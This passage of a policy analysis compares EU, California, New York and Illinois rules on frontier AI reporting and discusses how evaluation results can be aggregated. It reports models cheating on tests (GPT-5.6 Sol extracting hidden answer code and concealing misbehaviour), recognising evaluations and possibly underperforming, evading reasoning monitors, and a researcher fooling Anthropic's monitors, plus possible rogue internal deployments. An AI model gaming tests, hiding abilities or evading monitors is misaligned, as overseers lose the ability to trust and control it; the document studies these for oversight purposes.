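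A model that a company uses only internally doesn't trigger this duty, so SB 53 has a separate rule for internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, and the law doesn't require the office to agree.

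The law also leaves the contents of these summaries largely to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) noted that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information developers should give about internal models. It proposed questions such as how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. Without a list like this, a two-paragraph summary and a 50-page one might both comply.

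In California, developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, while the EU Code requires developers to report a serious theft even if nobody is hurt. California's definition does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed yet, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

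The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, but a single fine is unlikely to have much effect on a large developer's budget.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law, unlike earlier drafts, doesn't require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers. Kodama and Chen describe the law as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed safety frameworks and gives developers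 only 72 hours to report incidents.

Seventy-two hours may be too short for a developer to find out what happened, especially if another company has modified the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor as saying that, in such a case, the developer can describe the limits of what it knows. Tarn's board also needed an early report with its gaps marked when the bank had to estimate its exposure to Orvel.

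New York's way of organising oversight is also the closest to bank supervision. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have the power to write detailed rules. The department already supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers will help pay for the oversight, but this funding doesn't guarantee that the office will find enough technical experts.

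Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of this kind and the first to require an annual independent audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements begin in January 2028.

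The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks and reports. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and doesn't allow the developer to make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. But the auditor doesn't have to repeat any evaluations, so an audit could confirm that Larkfield followed its framework even if the framework called for poor tests.

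SB 315 also requires a release report and a summary of internal-use risk every three months, much as SB 53 does. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive these reports.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says this structure follows New York's. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's maximum as $1 million per violation, so the two accounts conflict on repeat violations there. Illinois also charges developers $1,000 for each day they fail to file or correct their disclosure statement. This resembles the ECB's periodic penalty payments, but it doesn't apply to late evaluation results.

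### One release under four sets of rules

Suppose Larkfield has signed the EU Code and is large enough for all three state laws to apply. It releases a new model, A4, in Europe and the United States on Monday 1 March 2027. Its public reports for the three states are due that day. The AI Office should also get the full Model Report that day, but if the Office accepts that Larkfield is acting in good faith, an interim report is enough until 22 March.

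On 10 April, Larkfield learns that somebody has stolen A4's weights. It has to tell the AI Office by 15 April. In California and Illinois it has nothing to report yet, because the theft hasn't hurt anyone. Then the thief uses the model to attack a hospital's computers and patients are injured. If Larkfield discovers this on 20 April and nobody is in further danger, it has to report to Illinois by 23 April and to California by 5 May.

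The main terms compare as follows:

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Mainly developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | As in California | As in California |
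| **Results due at release** | Full relevant results, methods and samples | Summary | Summary | Machine-readable summary |
| **Who gets them** | AI Office | Public | Public | Public |
| **Extra time at release** | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report | None | None | None |
| **Recurring reports** | Updated Model Report at least every six months, with exceptions | Summary of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus an annual audit |
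| **First incident report** | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| **Redaction** | Only national security laws can justify it in the AI Office's copy | Allowed in public reports for trade secrets, security, safety and legal reasons | Similar to California | As in California |
| **Maximum fine** | €15m or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m per violation; accounts conflict on repeats | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

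Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues describe state AI laws as a patchwork. For evaluation results, the laws work more like a national standard, because one well-written system card could probably satisfy all three states if Larkfield also provided a machine-readable version. Incident reporting is closer to a patchwork, since Larkfield has to meet different deadlines and report to different authorities.

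*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Of these 20, only the EU had a binding rule by 30 July 2026 that required developers to evaluate their models.

### No common format

None of these laws prescribes a common format that would let an authority combine results from several developers. Illinois comes closest, but "machine-readable" only means that software can read the file. Suppose Larkfield reports that A4 solved 44% of its cyber tasks with ten attempts at each, while a competitor reports 60% on a different set of tasks with one attempt. Even if both files are machine-readable, an official couldn't tell from these results which model is better at attacking computers.

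The EU Code requires more of the details needed for such a comparison, including the settings and scoring method for each test. But each developer can arrange these details in its own way, and the Code requires comparisons only between versions of the developer's own model. Officials would have to extract the details from each report before they could decide which results can be compared.

The Basel Committee told banks to build systems that could answer unexpected questions quickly, but the AI rules mostly specify which documents are due and contain much less about the systems that produce them. Under the Code, developers don't have to keep the evidence of their risk processes and key decisions in one place, as long as they can compile it when the AI Office asks. The Code also sets no time limit for sending additional samples from a test. Larkfield could therefore meet every release deadline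 with a team that copies figures from spreadsheets by hand.

The Code is closer to the Basel approach on incidents. It requires signatories to track relevant information before anything goes wrong, because by the time a developer hears of an incident, the records may be scattered or overwritten.

Smaller incidents can also go unreported. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU rules that found no way to combine related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. If criminals used Larkfield's model in 300 small thefts, no single theft might be serious enough to report, although the pattern would matter to an authority. The comparison also found no duty to report near misses. Under the Code, a near miss can require a new Model Report, and a developer must mention relevant near misses when it reports a serious incident, but it doesn't have to report them separately.

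This problem extends beyond Europe and the United States. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report called on countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the results could be compared.

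### What authorities do with the reports

The AI Office has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act it can ask for more information and test a model itself, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the office's staff have to read the reports first. When the Code appeared in July 2025, its drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They complained that its staff constantly had urgent deadlines and that nobody had the job of following frontier AI development. Such an office could handle five-page summaries more easily than full results, but it could also more easily miss a problem like Larkfield's.

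California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports. For the summaries of internal-use risk, the office only has to set up a confidential way to submit them and limit access to staff who need to see them. The law doesn't expressly tell it to review them. The office or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law doesn't expressly let them share the summaries.

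From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. This is the only part of SB 53 that requires anyone to combine what developers submit, and it doesn't cover evaluation results or internal-use summaries. The Attorney General must produce a similar report about whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology must review each year whether the law still covers the right models and companies.

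The incident report may contain very little because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If there is only one incident in a year, the office has no others to combine it with and may struggle to describe it without revealing the company. A report with no incidents could mean that models were safe, or that developers failed to notice or report incidents.

Illinois's first annual report is due by 1 January 2029. It must include combined information about incidents, and the agency can add anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The agency could therefore describe trends in evaluation results, but the law doesn't require it to.

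### Security and trade secrets

Developers have reasonable grounds for not publishing everything. If Larkfield explained exactly which requests its biology safeguards fail to block, it would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use such details to evade the company's controls. Information about internal models can also reveal business secrets, such as the start of a large training run months before a release. Competitors might respond by speeding up their own work.

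The laws address these concerns mainly by letting authorities see more than the public does. Under the EU Code, developers give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The Office must keep the report confidential. Developers publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details.

California and Illinois let developers redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Journalists and competitors can't use the states' public records laws to obtain incident reports or summaries of internal-use risk, which are exempt. In Illinois, a developer can also require auditors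 to read sensitive files on its premises without taking notes.

These protections address most of the objection to publication but are less convincing against the risk of theft, because an office that collects details of every developer's weakest safeguards becomes an attractive target. The AI Office faces more of this risk than the American states because it receives far more detail.

Redaction also has a drawback, because a reader of Larkfield's Californian report can't tell whether a missing result would have helped an attacker or merely embarrassed the company. The state could ask for the unredacted report, but it doesn't receive one automatically. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidential reporting can't remove the risk that a regulator will find a company's practices worrying. That risk is a weak reason to withhold information, because reporting is partly meant to reveal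 worrying practices.

Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold details of internal deployment than to withhold test scores. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers routinely publish results on some demanding tests when they release a model. A company that does this can't plausibly claim that every score is a secret, though it may have good reasons to keep the individual questions and answers private.

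### Washington's voluntary approach

The federal government relies on voluntary agreements. Under agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, developers let government experts examine models before release. This can give the government better evidence than a company's summary, because its own testers know how they ran each test. But a developer can stop taking part without breaking a reporting law.

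On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The auditor provision resembles the Illinois audit, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring the accord, whereas Illinois can penalise a large developer that doesn't hire an auditor.

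The federal preference for voluntary agreements puts the state laws in some doubt. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave several federal agencies a more active role in AI risks but kept the policy of avoiding "overly burdensome regulation". As of July, the federal government had not challenged the laws in California or New York, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm thought Illinois's law might be more open to challenge because it requires audits.

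SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and California may let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports instead if that standard is at least roughly as strict. Illinois has a similar arrangement for its whole law, but the federal standard must also match its requirements on risk assessment and independent audits. A voluntary accord would not meet that test. A weaker federal standard would free developers from the state requirements only if federal law overrode state law.

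## Can AI evaluation results be combined as bank exposures can?

A bank can add a loan in Frankfurt to a guarantee in Singapore because both are amounts of money. Tarn's staff had trouble finding the records and matching them to Orvel, but after that they only had to add up the amounts. AI evaluation results have no common unit. If a model solves 44% of a set of cyber-attack tasks and correctly answers 71% of a set of biology questions, the two percentages can't be meaningfully added.

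Banks can't add up all their risks either, and the Basel Committee never asked them to express every kind in the same unit. A fairer test for AI results is whether an authority can compare and combine them well enough to see which models need attention. It often can if one tester produced all the results under the same conditions. But the reporting laws mostly collect results that each developer produced under its own conditions, which an authority can rarely combine yet.

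### What a score depends on

An evaluation score is a function of at least five things, plus chance:

S = f(m, t, h, e, r) + chance

- **m** is the version of the model, including whether its safeguards were on
- **t** is the set of tasks
- **h** is the harness
- **e** is the elicitation, such as the number of attempts and the effort spent on prompts
- **r** is the scoring rule, which determines what counts as a success

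To compare two models, a tester changes m and keeps the other four the same. If the harness changes as well, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the model. A developer's report therefore has to state all five and the number of runs.

Elicitation alone can change a score dramatically. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each task at each attempt. With one attempt per task, it solves about 5% of them. With ten attempts, any one of which counts, it solves:

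1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The harness can matter as much. ARC-AGI-3 tests players in unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules they have to work out. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model works with. ARC Prize reasonably uses the 62.7% to compare companies, but an authority that wants to know what Astra can do with the best available tools should look at the 99.9%.

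Even a single evaluator's results may not be comparable. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on its standard suite of software tasks. In September METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. It chose these tasks to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. Because the tasks differed, an official can't use the two sets of results to rank the models.

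Test suites also have to change as models improve. In November METR updated its standard measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees judged none of them useful. A score like this also depends on who judges, which helps explain why Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say capabilities are getting harder to measure.

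### One model, three time horizons

METR's standard measure is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

When METR (2026) tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

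| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None; too long for the suite to measure reliably |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and the tasks were the same. Only the scoring rule changed.

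Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several long tasks, which are the most informative about where the curve crosses 50%. The interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a suite of over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two larger figures are far outside that range.

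METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also warned that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A developer that reported only "11.3 hours" would have followed METR's usual method, but its readers would not have known how fragile the figure was.

### Three successes or six

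Chance matters most when a test has few runs. The UK's AI Security Institute reported results for two checkpoints (saved versions) of one model on its simulated company network, which the model tries to break into. One checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10, a difference that chance could explain.

A Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that would be consistent with such a result. If p is the share of successes, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

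centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 10, the centre is 35.6% and the half-width is 24.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. The two intervals overlap from about 31% to 60%.

Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so a direct test is clearer. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes 37% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that one checkpoint is better. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

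More runs don't have to cost much. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours and $168 per run on Zero Energy, a newer range. At that price, 42 runs would cost about $7,000.

A few runs are enough to distinguish two models when the difference between them is large. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, which gives an interval of 76% to 100% for its success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and if it also had 12 attempts, its interval would be 0% to 24%.

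### Three models and a missing result

Suppose an authority receives results for three models: Larkfield's A5, and M2 and Q1 from two other invented developers. All of them used the same tasks. The authority's table leaves out the settings, as published tables often do:

| Model | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 146 of 200 (73%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| M2 | 13 of 50 (26%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |
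| Q1 | 44 of 50 (88%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | Not tested |

The authority might start by averaging each row, which gives 50% for A5, 30% for M2 and 69% for Q1. But Q1's average is inflated because it leaves out the test on which the others did worst.

An average can also hide important variation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. The average is 46%, which doesn't describe any of them well. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reduces this problem by averaging only within groups, such as cyber tasks at one of four levels of difficulty, but this leaves the reader with several figures to weigh instead of one.

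### Taking the worst result

In safety work, a model's most dangerous ability usually matters more than its average. The authority could therefore give each model its highest score on any test:

W(m) = the largest S(m, t) over all tests t

A5 scores 73% and M2 scores 50% on biology, while Q1 scores 88% on cyber. A weak result can't offset a dangerous one because it does not reduce the danger.

But this method treats percentages from different tests as if they meant the same thing, so the easiest test tends to determine the result. Answering 73% of the biology questions may be harmless if a textbook contains the answers, while solving 50% of the cyber tasks could be alarming.

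The method also rewards developers for testing less. If Q1's developer had skipped the cyber test, the model's worst result would have been 50%, the same as M2's. The authority could prevent this by counting every missing result as 100% until the developer supplies it. Q1 would then have the worst possible score because its autonomy result is missing, and its developer would have a good reason to run that test.

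### Setting thresholds

The authority could instead set a threshold for each test and flag the models that reach it:

F(m, t) = 1 if S(m, t) ≥ T(t), and 0 otherwise

Suppose the thresholds, T, are 60% for cyber, 70% for biology and 30% for autonomy. A5 gets a flag for biology, Q1 one for cyber, and M2 none. Using flags deals with the problem of units, because experts can decide separately for each test when a score becomes worrying.

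However, small differences in results can change the flags. A5's 95% interval for biology runs from 66% to 79%, so a second test could remove its flag. A more cautious authority could flag a model whenever the top of its interval reaches the threshold. A5 would then get all three flags, because its intervals for cyber and autonomy reach 63% and 43%. M2 would still have none. The cautious rule encourages developers to run larger tests, since these narrow the interval. If A5 had solved 250 of 500 cyber tasks, its interval would end at about 54% and it would avoid the cyber flag.

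Real thresholds are often harder to apply because they depend on judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had shared a private version of its report and a lot of other internal data, so the disagreement was not simply due to METR lacking information.

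Companies also define their thresholds differently. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. An authority that counted this rating together with a flag under Anthropic's policy would be combining results based on different thresholds.

### One number for each model

Examiners have a way of comparing pupils who sat different papers. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each candidate from the pattern of results. For AI models, the expected score is:

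P(m, t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(t) × (C(m) − D(t))))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this method for its Capabilities Index. The method can place models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

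The invented results are simple enough to work by hand. Set a to 1 for every test, and rearrange the formula:

C − D = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

If A5's capability is set to 0, its scores imply difficulties of about 0 for cyber, −1 for biology and +1 for autonomy. Given those difficulties, M2's three scores all imply a capability of about −1, so one number describes M2 well relative to A5.

Q1 doesn't fit, because its cyber score implies a capability of 2 and its biology score implies −1. The average is 0.5, slightly above A5's value. From this average, the formula predicts 62% for cyber, but Q1 scored 88%. It also predicts 38% for autonomy, a test that nobody ran. An official who saw only the index would think Q1 was slightly more capable than A5 and miss its exceptional skill at cyber-attacks. A real index estimates all the values together and uses many more tests, but it still reduces each model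 to a single capability value.

The size of a gap on such a scale is also hard to interpret. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A rise from 0 to 0.5 might therefore be a much bigger improvement than a rise from 0.5 to 1. An index can still help to rank models, but a ranking isn't enough to show that progress has doubled in speed. Claims about speed also depend on which models the index covers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), the estimated rate of improvement in Anthropic's models rises from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to 1.9 times when more of the company's internal models are included.

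A high position on the index also doesn't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's offices. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam similarly argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's data partly support this. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A 50% horizon for this work would be a few hours at most, well below the 11.3 hours that METR estimated for the older GPT-5.6 Sol using its usual rule. But OpenAI used different tasks and judged success differently, so the gap doesn't prove that either figure is wrong.

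### Keeping a shared record

The authority could also refuse to reduce the results to a verdict at first and require every developer to fill in the same record for each test. If k is the number of successes in n trials, each entry is:

R = (m, t, h, e, r, k, n)

Officials would compare two models only where t, h, e and r match. Checklists of what to record already exist, including those by McCaslin et al. and Batzner et al.

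Suppose the authority now collects this information and learns that Q1 had ten attempts at each cyber task, while A5 and M2 had one. If all the tasks were equally hard for Q1, its success rate with one attempt would be about 19%, because:

1 − 0.81¹⁰ = 88%

If Q1 could solve the same 44 tasks every time and never the other six, its rate with one attempt would be 88%. Its actual rate could be anywhere between these two cases. Q1 might be the best of the three models at cyber-attacks or the worst, but the worst-case score, the flags and the index all used its 88% as if it were comparable with the other results. An authority therefore needs the record before it can use the other methods properly.

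Charnock and colleagues suggest a possible minimum record for models that developers use internally. Developers would report scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that these benchmarks are hard to run reliably and warn that the strongest models may be close to the maximum score, so the benchmarks may soon be of little use for comparing models.

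A shared record can show that A5 is better than M2 at cyber-attacks, but the official who reads it must still make the hardest decision, which is whether A5 is too dangerous to release.

### When the test changes the result

Unlike a loan, an AI model may behave differently when it is being examined, and the resulting error can go either way. Cheating on a test makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test could underperform to hide a dangerous ability, or refuse harmful requests that it would otherwise accept. An authority can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin, because it doesn't know which way to adjust.

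thezvi reports that OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised evaluations than it had with GPT-6 Astra. Both models did about equally well on most alignment tests, but he thinks this means losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading. That inference is speculative, but the scores alone can't refute it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly thinks it is hard to tell whether companies' training has only taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

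A better safety score can even be a reason for more concern. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, since this suggested OpenAI would catch more serious problems too. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. None of the four aggregation methods can account for this possibility.

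One answer is to use held-out tests, whose tasks the tester keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. The AI Security Institute spent five months preparing Zero Energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it, so they could not have memorised the solution. But the institute had expected the test to last much longer, and once every leading model can solve it, testers will need a new test to tell the models apart.

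Held-out tests also don't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. The institute called its result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it suspected that the models could do more than they had shown. But the models faced no human defenders and had no safeguards against cyber misuse, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with them against a defended network.

Another answer is to have a second team repeat the test. This can catch copying errors and stop a developer from reporting only its best run. But if the team repeats the test exactly, it will repeat any flaws, and a model that recognised the first test will probably recognise the second. The team would do better to repeat some runs exactly and change the wording or setting in others.

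Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it uncovered many cases of cheating. The method works only while models reveal their intentions in their reasoning. In some tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

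### Comparing four developers at once

An evaluator with access to several AI companies can ask the same questions about each, as METR could for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them.

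METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's infrastructure. To compare incidents from different companies, it scored each one on how far the AI agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user intended and on how much the agent had done to hide this. The scoring still requires judgement, but it let METR put a false claim of success and an escape from a restricted system on the same chart.

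METR also examined whether the companies would catch a misbehaving agent. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, he managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. He would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered his notes and brainstorming, so a model that has to plan in writing would find evading the monitors much harder.

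METR concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to stop it. These conclusions apply to the companies as a group, so they don't show which company has the weakest controls. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which confidential evidence became public, as METR explained when it announced the project.

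METR's approach is closer to a bank inspection than to any of the formulas. METR weighed different kinds of evidence against one question, which avoids adding up unlike scores but leaves outsiders unable to recalculate the conclusion. Cotra argues more broadly that opaque judgement is a poor foundation for safety standards. METR can at least repeat the exercise and compare its conclusions over time. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of risk assessment between August and October 2026.

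### Tracing a score to its source

AI developers could borrow data lineage from banks and trace a score from the report to the table and then to the log of each run. These records would expose copying mistakes like Larkfield's and let a tester recalculate a result under different rules. METR could give three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it knew which attempts had involved cheating. If it had kept only the 11.3-hour figure, it could not have calculated the other two.

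The parallel with banks is weaker once a result has been traced to its source record. Two accountants will normally agree on the amount in Tarn's loan contract, but two evaluators reading the same log of what a model did may disagree about whether it solved the task or cheated. Lineage also does not make different tests comparable. If Larkfield and a competitor use different cyber tasks, perfect records will clarify how the tests differ, but nobody will be able to rank the models from the results.

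A bank's supervisor can also demand to see its confidential records, while METR has to rely on a company's consent. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't trace the conclusions to their sources.

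Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would help others speed up theirs. This is a reasonable argument against publication, but it doesn't apply to a regulator that can keep the evidence confidential.

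Anthropic had announced a separate arrangement on 15 October, three weeks before METR published its assessment. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. They can now trace many more figures to their sources, but may still be unsure what the figures mean. In the October assessment, METR had seen the evidence that Anthropic later redacted, and still found several plausible ways to interpret much of it.

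## Have AI developers met their reporting deadlines?

Twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Ten published finished frameworks by then or within a few weeks, two did so later, and eight never did. The record under the newer laws looks better where documents are public, but the most informative filings are confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer sent them on time or at all.

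A required document can be missing, late or too thin to be useful. If the document is public, anyone who knows the deadline can spot the first two failures, but spotting the third takes close reading. Outsiders can't check for any of these failures when the document is confidential.

### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to red-team their models and protect unreleased weights from theft. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, all 16 also said they would publish frameworks for managing risks from their models before the next summit, held in Paris almost nine months later, in February 2025.

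Four more companies joined later, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The 20 companies ended up as follows:

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Finished framework by the deadline or within weeks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Finished later | NVIDIA (probably by a few weeks), xAI (by six months) |
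| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The first row comes from an early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the frameworks. That version included xAI's draft, published in February 2025, but not NVIDIA's framework, which METR was counting by March. METR therefore probably compiled that version within about six weeks of the deadline, and one or two of the ten could have been slightly late.

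Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks companies' promises, judged the original 16 signatories more harshly, finding that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta was one of the ten even though it had published a framework, because The Midas Project also checked the content. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

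xAI was both late and less specific when it finished. It gave itself until 10 May 2025 to turn its draft into a final framework and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version appeared in August. By then xAI had released its Grok 4 model, whose results on cyber tests were above the danger thresholds in the draft. The final version no longer contained those thresholds, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

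Most of the companies that had published nothing by the deadline didn't publish later either. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 frameworks, the same number as in March. These companies faced no penalty and no authority was following up, so they had little reason to publish once the summit was over.

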